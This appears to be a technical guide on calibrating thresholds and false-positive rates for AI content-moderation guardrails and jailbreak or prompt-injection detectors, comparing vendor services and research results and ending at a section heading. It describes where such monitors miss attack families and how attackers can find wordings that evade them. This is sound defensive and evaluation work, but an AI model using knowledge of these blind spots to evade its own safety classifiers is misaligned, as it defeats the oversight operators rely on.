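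The service also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, but the guide doesn't give the cut-off scores for these flags. A contributor to *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, argues that they aren't 0.5. A score of 0 can also mean that a category doesn't apply to the input. Seven of the categories cover only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in all of them, whatever it shows.

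Azure's levels are the easiest to compare with a written policy, because Microsoft publishes definitions and examples for safe, low, medium and high content in each category. Some of the definitions don't match what the level names suggest. In the June 2026 version, the examples of low-severity self-harm content include a person asking for advice about thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide, so Azure would flag this request for help at the Low setting. References to the Holocaust that don't endorse it count as medium violence, although the definition of "safe" also covers historical contexts. For images, a campaign against hate speech is an example of low-severity hate.

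An operator would probably count all of these as false positives, but the classifier is working as Microsoft intended. Raising the threshold to permit them also permits everything else at the same level. The levels also don't measure the classifier's confidence, so an operator can't tell a clear case of medium severity from an uncertain one.

Google's Gemini API blocks on probability alone. The version on Google Cloud can do the same or use a second method, called "severity", that considers both probability and severity. Google describes the Cloud thresholds as blocking an answer when either score reaches the chosen level. Read literally, this means that adding severity can only block more answers, so the most lenient setting would still block the answer in the sample output.

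The default method also differs between sources. The June 2026 guide lists severity as the default for current models, the web console uses only probability, and Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, a reference page for another of its programming interfaces, lists probability as the default. Operators should therefore choose the method explicitly. They also have to turn the filters on for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, because both products leave them off by default.

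Google's guide doesn't list the scores that separate the levels, but its sample outputs narrow them down. A severity of 0.28 counts as low and 0.31 as medium. A probability of 0.72 counts as medium, so "Block few" would allow an answer that the filter rates as 72% likely to be harmful.

Bedrock's ordinary filters act on confidence, which they report only as none, low, medium or high. In June 2026, Amazon added an API that returns numbers, blocks nothing and lets the operator set the threshold (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). For harmful content and prompt attacks, the number is a "severity score" with six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which allows at most five useful thresholds.

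As of June 2026, AWS's *Score definitions* says that this score measures how strongly content matches a category's definition, not how certain the model is. Even a mild insult could score 1.0, so the score isn't quite severity in the usual sense. Content that scores 0.8 for insults may therefore be less serious than content that scores 0.8 for violence, and an operator can't convert a filter strength into a threshold on the new score without testing both.

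### Scores and model updates

A threshold that an operator has tested stays valid only while the vendor leaves the guardrail alone. The vendors make different promises about this.

| Service | Documentation as of | What it returns | Position on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | November 2026 | Score from 0 to 1 | OpenAI plans continuous upgrades, after which thresholds may need recalibrating |
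| Azure guardrails | June 2026 | Severity level | None stated |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | June 2026 | Probability and severity, each from 0 to 1 | Google doesn't change the filter for a model version it has released |
| Gemini API | October 2026 | Error code if blocked | None stated |
| Bedrock filters | August to November 2026 | Confidence level | The operator chooses between two tiers |

Microsoft also sells the Azure classifier as a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety. According to Open Exam Prep's study guide *2.1 Azure AI Content Safety Overview*, the service returns a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for text by default and uses the full scale from 0 to 7 on request. Microsoft's guide to the levels doesn't mention updates. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote there in August that the company updates its filter from time to time without always announcing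 it and has no public changelog.

OpenAI promised in its 2024 announcement that scores would be much more consistent across future models, but it now warns in its guide that thresholds may need recalibrating. The model itself seems to have changed little, since OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes the one released in September 2024. OpenAI ended access to the older text-only models in October 2025, and the current model isn't on the list of upcoming retirements it published in November 2026.

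The June 2026 document also reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all detection rates. The area ranges from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. An operator could reasonably trust the sexual-content score more, but can't derive a false positive rate from these figures, because they come from test sets and aren't tied to any threshold.

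Google's promise is the most useful to an operator, but it lasts only until the operator moves to a new version of Gemini, when the filter may change too. Amazon introduced its two tiers in June 2025. The older tier, Classic, supports English, French and Spanish, and the newer one, Standard, supports many more languages. As of November 2026, AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that operators stay on Classic if they have tuned thresholds there for checking answers against source documents and haven't re-tested them on Standard.

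Amazon has come closest to publishing an FPR. In its announcement of the tiers, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it claims over 78% recall and over 88% balanced accuracy for Standard in 14 common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign inputs that pass, so figures of exactly 78% and 88% would imply an FPR of 2%. But both figures are minimums, and 90% recall with the same balanced accuracy would imply an FPR of 14%.

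### Poly-Guard

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, on more than 100,000 examples. They collected over 150 real policies from eight domains, such as finance and law, and extracted more than 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with safe examples on the same topics. The detection rates for the three vendors' services vary widely between domains:

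| Domain | Azure | Bedrock | OpenAI's current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 12.7% | 27.9% | 14.7% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 4.8% |
| Education | 1.8% | 43.9% | 3.7% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 37.4% | 0.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 46.9% |

Much of this is due to which categories each service covers. Azure's are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. None of these covers money laundering or forged legal documents, and changing the severity setting doesn't add them. Bedrock has a category for misconduct and OpenAI has one for illicit acts, which probably explains their better results on cybersecurity. Coverage can't fully explain the messaging results, since threats and hate speech are common problems there and all three services have categories for them.

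The table has one result per service, so it doesn't show how much an operator could gain by changing a setting. The closest comparison is between two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guardrail, Permissive and Defensive. Defensive detected 60.9% of the harmful finance examples and Permissive 32.0%. On messaging, the rates were 70.6% and 48.6%. How strict a vendor makes its guardrail can therefore matter as much as which vendor an operator picks.

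Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms, because precision was higher than recall. On social media, precision averaged 70.1% and recall 47.9% across all 19 guardrails. But about half of the test examples are safe, so a guardrail with exactly those two figures would have an FPR of about 20%. That is high for an operator aiming for 0.1%, even allowing for safe examples written to resemble harmful ones.

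The results are also becoming outdated. Poly-Guard appeared in June 2025, the same month as Bedrock's Standard tier, so its Bedrock figures probably come from the older filters. One of the two OpenAI models it tested is no longer available.

### Building a table of settings and false-positive rates

An operator can measure the FPR of every setting with a single sample of their own traffic, starting by recording the ratings without blocking anything. OpenAI's service always returns ratings without blocking, and Azure's annotations include categories that the operator hasn't chosen to filter. Bedrock has a detect-only option. On Google Cloud, the operator needs the BLOCK_NONE setting, which is restricted to some users, because OFF returns no scores. The Gemini API returns only an error when it blocks something, so the operator has to run the sample once at each setting.

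Next, people label the sample without seeing the ratings. They need to read only the inputs that the strictest setting flags, which leaves out most of the sample. A stricter setting flags everything that a more lenient one does, so an input that the strictest setting passes can't be a false positive at any setting.

Suppose an operator rates 20,000 random requests by the highest level each receives in any category. The strictest setting flags 640, and reviewers find 40 of them harmful and 600 benign. Harm is rare in this traffic, so the operator can treat the other 19,360 as benign, which gives 19,960 benign requests in all.

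| Setting | Benign requests flagged | Realised FPR | 95% interval | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 12 | 0.06% | 0.03% to 0.11% | 18 |
| Medium and above | 120 | 0.60% | 0.50% to 0.72% | 32 |
| Low and above | 600 | 3.0% | 2.8% to 3.3% | 40 |

The last column shows the tradeoff at each step, but it isn't a detection rate because nobody read the requests that passed. Moving from the first setting to the second catches 14 more harmful requests and adds 108 false flags, or about eight for each extra catch. The next step adds 60 false flags for each extra catch, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a false flag.

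No setting in the table gives an FPR close to 0.2%, but the operator can get closer by using different settings for different categories. Suppose 90 of the 108 benign requests rated medium got that rating only for violence, because many users write crime fiction. If the operator flags violence only when it is rated high and flags every other category from medium up, false flags fall from 120 to 30, an FPR of 0.15%. The operator should then recount how many harmful requests these settings flag and confirm both counts on new traffic.

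The table also needs separate rows for groups of users who may fare worse than average. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and warns that false-positive rates may vary in others. Suppose 5% of the benign requests in the example, or 998, were in Polish. If the middle setting falsely flagged 60 of them, the FPR for Polish would be 6%, ten times the overall rate.

The model's answers also need their own table of thresholds. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. If an operator chooses thresholds using prompts and then applies them to answers, the system may therefore block refusals, and the user gets an error message instead of an explanation or a helpline number.

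## Testing whether a threshold holds on other traffic

Every way of choosing a threshold, from a vendor's named settings to the conformal p-value, relies on benign traffic resembling the sample the operator measured. When it doesn't, the false-positive rate (FPR) can be several times the target. To find this out before deployment, the operator has to test the threshold on other data.

### How far the rate can move

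Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. Let *P* be the distribution of benign scores in the calibration data and *Q* their distribution in the traffic. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of scores *A*:

$$\varepsilon = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The FPR is the probability of one such set, the scores at or above the threshold, so it can't change by more than ε. If the threshold has an FPR of α under *P*, then under *Q*

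$$\alpha - \varepsilon \le \text{FPR} \le \alpha + \varepsilon$$

If the target FPR is 1% and the distance ε is 0.05, the actual FPR can be as high as 6%, which happens if 5% of benign traffic moves from below the threshold to above it. If the threshold is 0.9 and the same 5% moves from a score of 0.1 to 0.2 instead, the distance is still 0.05 but the FPR stays at 1%. The conformal guarantee weakens in the same way, from α to α + ε.

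The bound is little help in choosing a threshold. When ε is 0.05, it can't guarantee an FPR of 1% at any threshold, because even a threshold that flags none of the calibration distribution might flag 5% of the traffic. Estimating ε also requires benign scores from the traffic, and an operator who has those can measure the FPR directly. The bound does show how sensitive a strict target is to small changes in traffic. At a target of 0.1%, a change that affects one benign request in 200 could raise the FPR sixfold, to 0.6%.

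### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how far thresholds drift for five detectors of jailbreak prompts. Four use a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of a bank of reference prompts, and GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and scores how improbable it is.

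The team ran each detector with four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They set every threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both of which contain real users' messages to chatbots. These are the FPRs on ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
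|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% for all but one of the 20 combinations, HiddenDetect on Mistral. A threshold based on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but if that were the only source of error, the FPR should be below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 FPRs in the table are higher than that. MTK's FPR on held-out Dolly prompts was close to 5%, so its 27.2% FPR on WildChat with Mistral implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.22 between its score distributions on Dolly and WildChat prompts.

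The gap for MTK and the probe is partly due to their reference data, which also included Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact overlaps, but other prompts from the same source still scored unusually low, which lowered the threshold. This can't explain the whole gap, because windowed perplexity has no reference data and its FPR was still 12% to 17%. Neither the small calibration set nor stray attacks among the "benign" WildChat prompts explains the gap. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on Dolly, and removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers changed little.

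Calibrating on ToxicChat brought the rates back near 5%, and detection changed with them. The detection rates here are averages over twelve families of published jailbreak attacks:

| Detector and model | Dolly threshold: FPR | Dolly threshold: detection | ToxicChat threshold: FPR | ToxicChat threshold: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
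| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The probe did not achieve 95.4% detection at a 5% FPR on traffic from real users. A developer who advertised those two figures together would have measured the 5% on one population and ignored the false flags in another. Thresholds transferred imperfectly between ToxicChat and WildChat, but better than thresholds set on Dolly did.

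At a 1% target, no detector that reads the model's internals averaged more than 41.6% detection, a rate the probe reached on Llama-3.

### How a high AUROC can hide a missed attack

The averages also conceal large differences between attack families. These are MTK's detection rates with the ToxicChat thresholds, for five of the twelve families:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
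|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| IJP | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |

On Llama-3, MTK detected one SAA prompt in 500, yet its AUROC for that family was 0.918. This AUROC means that, on average, an SAA prompt scores higher than about 92% of benign prompts. But a threshold with a 5% FPR is higher than the scores of 95% of benign prompts, so a family's prompts can outscore most benign prompts and still fall below the threshold. In general, a detector can have an AUROC of up to 1 − *F* for a family and still detect none of it at an FPR of *F*, so even an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee any detections at a 1% FPR.

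SAA prompts get nearly identical scores. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of them at a measured FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Scores are usually more spread out. If attack and benign scores both followed bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.918 would correspond to a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% FPR. A larger set of SAA prompts with 850 different requests gave almost the same detection rates as the released set, whose prompts all make the same underlying request, so the shared request does not seem to explain the similar scores.

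Other families show the same problem as SAA. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%, and nine still did when SAA was excluded. Windowed perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model, but at the 1% target it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. An operator choosing a second detector may therefore do better with a weak one that makes different mistakes than with a strong one that misses the same prompts as the first.

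AUROC was also a poor guide to which model MTK protects best. At a target FPR of 1%, MTK detected 36.9% of attacks on Vicuna, where its average AUROC was lowest (0.912), and 17.4% on Llama-3, where it was highest (0.962). Some of that difference comes from noise in the thresholds. The realised FPR was 2.0% on Vicuna (ten false flags in 500 prompts) and 0.6% on Llama-3 (three in 500).

### The effect of reference data

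MTK's misses depend heavily on which 1,600 reference prompts it uses, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it sorts the references by distance from the new prompt and takes the average rank of the nearest benign ones. If the three nearest benign references rank first, third and sixth, the average is 3.3. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scores how unusual the averages across layers are compared with those of benign prompts. So replacing some of the references can change a prompt's score.

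Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA and recalibrating the threshold for a 5% FPR. The table shows detection rates averaged over three reference banks:

| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other eleven families, before | Other eleven families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
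| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same references with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA detection near zero on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the improvement on those two models came from the content of the new references. Adding examples of a missed attack to the references can fix detection of that attack, but it lowered average detection of the other attacks on all four models. On Mistral, it also failed to fix detection of the missed attack. A developer who updates the references has to retest every attack family.

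Detection also depends on which references are randomly drawn for the bank. On Mistral, redrawing them while holding the test prompts fixed gave SAA detection rates from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the earlier table comes from the random seed in MTK's published configuration, while the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. By average AUROC, the published seeds ranked first of those tested on three models and second on the fourth. Whatever the reason for choosing them, results from one seed poorly predict what another installation will get.

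These experiments used older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and attackers who didn't adapt to the detector. Three of the twelve families had fewer than 50 prompts. The exact rates may not carry over to newer systems, but the argument about AUROC is arithmetic, so it applies to any guardrail.

### Holding out whole datasets

Tehabsim and colleagues changed the data used for the threshold, but a guardrail can also fail because its training data came from the same sources as its test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of attacks and benign text, totaling 105,000 inputs, and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. In ordinary cross-validation, which trains on a random part of the data and tests on the rest, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained the probe on the others, the pooled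 AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

A random split lets a probe succeed by recognising where a text came from. Eleven of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a feature that identifies Enron emails also predicts "benign". A separate classifier identified an input's dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. It is less clear whether such shortcuts cause the gap. When Fomin removed the identifiable shortcuts from a related classifier, its average AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, didn't close the gap either.

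At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had a pooled FPR of 6.8% on benign datasets it hadn't trained on. No operator of a single product would necessarily see that figure, because the rate depends on the source:

| Benign source left out of training | FPR |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron emails | 17.4% |

Tehabsim and colleagues used Dolly prompts to set the thresholds that failed. These prompts were still the easiest for Fomin's probe, which had not been trained on any of them. Such curated instructions may therefore be easy to recognise as harmless, which would make them a poor basis for a threshold.

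The threshold with the highest F1 also varied, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. This range slightly exaggerates the problem, because F1 favours a low threshold when most inputs are attacks, and attacks make up 95% of one of the two datasets at 0.01. However, they make up only 37% of the other.

Leaving one dataset out of training may still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in. On two datasets of plainly harmful requests, average accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and 44.6% when Fomin left out the whole category.

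Published results for ordinary text classifiers show the same effect on false flags. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained several small classifiers, then tested them on new examples from the training sources and on sources left out entirely. The precision they report isn't comparable between the two tests, because attacks made up 16% of the first and 3.5% of the second. But precision, detection rate and the number of inputs together determine the FPR:

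| Classifier | FPR, familiar sources | FPR, new sources | Detection rate, familiar sources | Detection rate, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.5% | 3.1% | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| DeBERTa | 0.4% | 2.9% | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | 0.1% | 0.0% | 61.8% | 39.6% |

On new sources, DeBERTa's false positive rate rose about sevenfold, while its AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976. The random forest, which classifies text only by which words occur in it, produced almost no false positives on these sources but missed more attacks, so an operator who monitored only false positives would have thought it had transferred perfectly.

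### One threshold on many benchmarks

Developers often tune a separate threshold for each benchmark, which hides this kind of variation. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, instead applied one threshold across 16 public benchmarks to test Gate, a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. The pooled FPR was 1.0%, and the detection rate was 95.4%.

Goehausen and Sousa chose the threshold using the same predictions from which they report the 1.0%, so that figure shows that a suitable threshold exists, but not that it would hold on new data. The rate varied even across these benchmarks. It was 1.4% on benign prompts from WildGuard and 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. On BIPIA, F1 was 80.2% with the shared threshold and 91.9% with one tuned to that benchmark. They acknowledge that tuning and scoring on the same examples slightly inflates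 such matched results.

Selecting the threshold by F1 in five training runs on different parts of the data gave 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. These values span nearly half the scale, although the paper describes them as tightly clustered. F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7% in all five runs, which mostly shows that F1 does little to constrain the threshold when about 73% of the examples are attacks. The FPR is much more sensitive to the threshold. Moving from the threshold that gave a 1.0% FPR to 0.50 raised the FPR to 4.2% and the pooled F1 by 1.3 points.

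The paper also proposes a direct measure of how well a threshold transfers across sources. The tester finds the threshold that gives the target FPR on each source alone, then takes the standard deviation of the differences between these thresholds and the shared one. This measure is useful for comparing versions of one guardrail but less useful for comparing different guardrails, because a gap of 0.1 can be trivial on one guardrail's scores and very large on another's if those scores are saturated.

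### A displaced threshold or a lost ranking

When a threshold fails on a new source, the operator needs to know whether moving it would help. Suppose 1% of benign inputs score above 0.60 in the calibration data and most attacks score about 0.80. On a new source, every score is 0.30 lower. The old threshold of 0.60 now catches almost nothing, but a threshold of 0.30 restores both the 1% FPR and the old detection rate because the guardrail still ranks inputs in the same order. If attacks now score below benign inputs, or their scores overlap much more than before, no threshold can restore the old performance.

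Biswas found both problems with prompt-injection detectors whose thresholds he had set for a 1% FPR on ordinary prompts. These are their FPRs on other benign inputs:

| Benign inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign prompts from a jailbreak test set | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
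| Documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Prompts full of suspicious words (NotInject) | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

The thresholds come from only 399 benign prompts, and about four of those scored above each threshold, so an FPR of 2% on similar prompts would be unsurprising. Sampling noise that small can't explain an FPR of 46%. The detector with the lowest FPR differs from row to row, so an operator can't choose one by its FPR on someone else's documents or prompts.

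On documents with hijacking instructions, ProtectAI-v2's scores no longer reliably ranked attacks above benign text, while Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC of 0.91 suggests that its ranking mostly held and its threshold was in the wrong place. But the SAA results show that an AUROC of 0.91 isn't enough to confirm this. A better check is to set a new threshold that gives the same FPR on part of the new benign data, then measure detection at that threshold.

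| Result at the new threshold | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection returns to its old level | Displaced threshold | Recalibrate on this traffic |
| Detection stays low, but a slightly higher FPR restores it | Attacks crowded just below the threshold | Accept a higher FPR or add another detector |
| Detection stays low at every tolerable FPR | Lost ranking | Retrain or replace the guardrail |

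In one of their tests, Shire and Kim count a probe as blinded to a category of harm only if detection falls by at least ten percentage points at both the old threshold and one reset after the change. Without the second condition, they would also count cases that recalibration alone could fix.

### Subjects, languages and length

A threshold can meet its target on a service's whole traffic and miss it badly on one subject. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained to block information about chemical weapons, flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that includes school and college subjects. They flagged 26.05% of chemistry questions from GPQA, which are at graduate level. If questions like those in GPQA made up 1% of benign traffic, they would add 0.26 percentage points to the overall FPR, more than twice a 0.1% budget.

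Exam questions aren't typical of what users ask, so the Anthropic team also tested the classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, half with a single turn and half with several. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of them in addition to those the model itself refused, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added to refusals across ordinary traffic. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some false flags come from limited understanding of chemistry rather than from the policy.

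Operators can't always predict which subjects will be wrongly flagged. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations without anyone reading them individually. The researchers looked for groups that the safety classifiers flagged but that seemed harmless, and found false flags on requests for résumé advice, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and help choosing a profile picture. A test set limited to obviously sensitive subjects would have missed all three.

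A threshold also needs to be tested in each language. Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowered F1 far more in Arabic than in English, and a threshold tuned in English could also perform worse in other languages. Testing on translations of the English calibration prompts shows the effect of language alone, because the subjects stay the same. Measuring the FPR for Polish users, though, requires benign prompts they wrote themselves, because they may ask about different things and write less formally than the translations.

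Tests of length can mislead if testers lengthen prompts unrealistically. Long prompts can raise the FPR enormously, as one of the Gemini probes showed, but Biswas found that the content of the extra text matters too. He surrounded harmlessly worded hijacking instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. ProtectAI-v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. A tester who used padding to simulate long documents would have concluded that length raises this detector's scores, when real documents lower them. Tests of conversation length should therefore use real conversations, scored with all the earlier turns that the guardrail would receive in use.

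Public benchmarks leave out many of these groups. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge gaps in their test, including less widely spoken languages, very long documents, and specialised writing such as contracts and clinical notes.

### A test protocol

The following test needs labelled data from several sources, but no new training unless the operator also trains the guardrail.

1. Split the data by source. A source can be a dataset, a customer, an app or a template that generates many similar requests. Keep some benign and some harmful sources entirely out of training and calibration, and keep closely related sources on the same side of the split. Remove near-duplicates that appear on both sides.
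2. Freeze the scorer and choose the threshold without looking at the held-out sources. Record both.
3. Apply the threshold to each benign group and report its realised FPR with a 95% interval. Include groups by subject, language and length as well as by source.
4. Apply the same threshold to each attack family and report every detection rate with the number of attacks tested, not just the average.
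5. Where a group or family fails, set a new threshold on half of its benign data and test it on the other half, to find out whether recalibration would help.
6. If the guardrail depends on reference prompts or random seeds, repeat the test with several and report the range.

The split in step 1 can matter even within one application. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests guardrails that compare texts for similarity, found that thresholds calibrated on one set of request templates missed their target FPR on new templates. This happened even though the thresholds had been set to limit false flags so tightly that the guardrails detected almost nothing.

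In steps 3 and 4, the tester should count the flags that the threshold produces instead of reading the rates off a smoothed curve. Suppose one threshold gives an FPR of 0.2% and 40% detection, and the next available one gives 3.1% and 80%. A straight line between these points passes through 51% detection at a 1% FPR, but no available threshold gives that result. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* rechecked 21 classifier configurations whose published results came from such interpolation. Applying the thresholds directly changed the FPR in 19 of them, and at least one of the two rates in all 21.

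Suppose a test of a threshold with a 1% target gives these results:

| Benign group | Inputs | Flagged | Realised FPR | 95% interval | FPR ÷ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 6,400 | 70 | 1.1% | 0.9% to 1.4% | 1.1 |
| Coding | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.7% | 0.3 |
| Chemistry | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 3.6% to 6.3% | 4.8 |
| Conversations over 30 turns | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 1.0 |

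The last column, a measure that Shire and Kim use, makes groups with different targets easy to compare. The threshold holds for general requests and clearly fails for chemistry. Long conversations match the target exactly, but with only three flags their true rate could be nearly 3%, so the operator needs more of these conversations before drawing a conclusion. Coding is well under its limit, but if that is because the guardrail gives everything about code a low score, it may also miss attacks that involve code. The detection rates from step 4 will show whether it does.

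When many groups are tested, some will appear to miss the target by chance. Even if a threshold met its target exactly in each of 40 groups, on average about two of the 95% intervals would exclude the target. The operator should therefore retest a group with a surprising result on new inputs before changing anything, unless the excess is as large as the one for chemistry here.

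## Monitoring and recalibrating a guardrail in use

A threshold that passes every test before launch can still drift from its target because users, attackers and the underlying model change. An operator typically has millions of scores but very few labels. The operator can tell from the scores that something has changed, but usually needs labels to find out whether the guardrail has got worse.

### What the flag rate can't show

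| Quantity | What the operator needs to measure it |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | A count of flags |
| Distribution of scores | Logged scores |
| Detection of known attacks | A stored set of labelled attacks, scored again |
| Precision and realised FPR | Labels for a random sample of flagged inputs |
| Detection rate on live traffic | Labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged inputs |

The flag rate combines the prevalence π, the detection rate *D* and the false-positive rate *F*:

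$$\text{flag rate} = \pi D + (1-\pi)F$$

The same flag rate can result from many combinations of three quantities: the share of requests that are harmful, the share of harmful requests the guardrail flags, and the share of harmless requests it flags. Suppose a guardrail that flagged 10,890 of a million requests a day starts flagging 20,000. Users may be sending more harmful requests, or more harmless ones that look harmful.

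| | More false alarms | More harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 11,236 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 10,112 |
| False flags | 19,100 | 9,888 |
| FPR | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 4.5% | 51% |

In the first case, the operator should consider a higher threshold. In the second, there is a real wave of attacks, and a higher threshold would let more of them through.

The flag rate can also stay the same while the guardrail gets worse. If attackers find a wording that the guardrail never flags and send 1,000 such requests a day, the detection rate halves from 90% to 45%, but the number of flags hardly changes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes this point about block rates, since harmful traffic that a classifier misses looks the same as the ordinary traffic it passes.

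### What a labelled sample adds

Reviewers could tell the two cases in the table apart by reading 50 randomly chosen flagged requests. They would expect to find about two harmful requests in the first case and 25 in the second.

A few hundred labels also give a good estimate of the FPR, because the operator already knows the exact number of flags. If 18 of 400 sampled flagged requests are harmful, about 19,100 of the 20,000 flags (95.5%) are false. Nearly all of the million requests are benign, so the FPR is about 1.9%.

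The detection rate is much harder to estimate because the misses are scattered among the unflagged requests. On a normal day in this example, the guardrail passes 989,110 requests, 100 of which are harmful. A random sample of 2,000 passed requests would contain no misses about 80% of the time. Finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 1,480 misses that day, so the detection rate could be as low as 38%.

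Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on requests that score just below the threshold, but the operator then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total. Suppose they read a random 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests and a random 1,000 of the other 969,110. Each harmful request they find counts as 20 misses if it came from the first group and about 969 if it came from the second. The sum is an unbiased estimate of total misses, but one chance find in the second group would add nearly a thousand to it.

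*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same kind of correction for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. People label everything the detector flags and a small random share of what it passes, and the system then updates the threshold. The paper's "false positives" are unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, so they correspond to a guardrail's misses. *ASAT* (2025) updates the scoring function as well as the threshold. But its guarantees assume that the labels are correct and that the distribution of unfamiliar inputs stays the same, and attackers have a strong incentive to change that distribution.

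### Alarms on the score distribution

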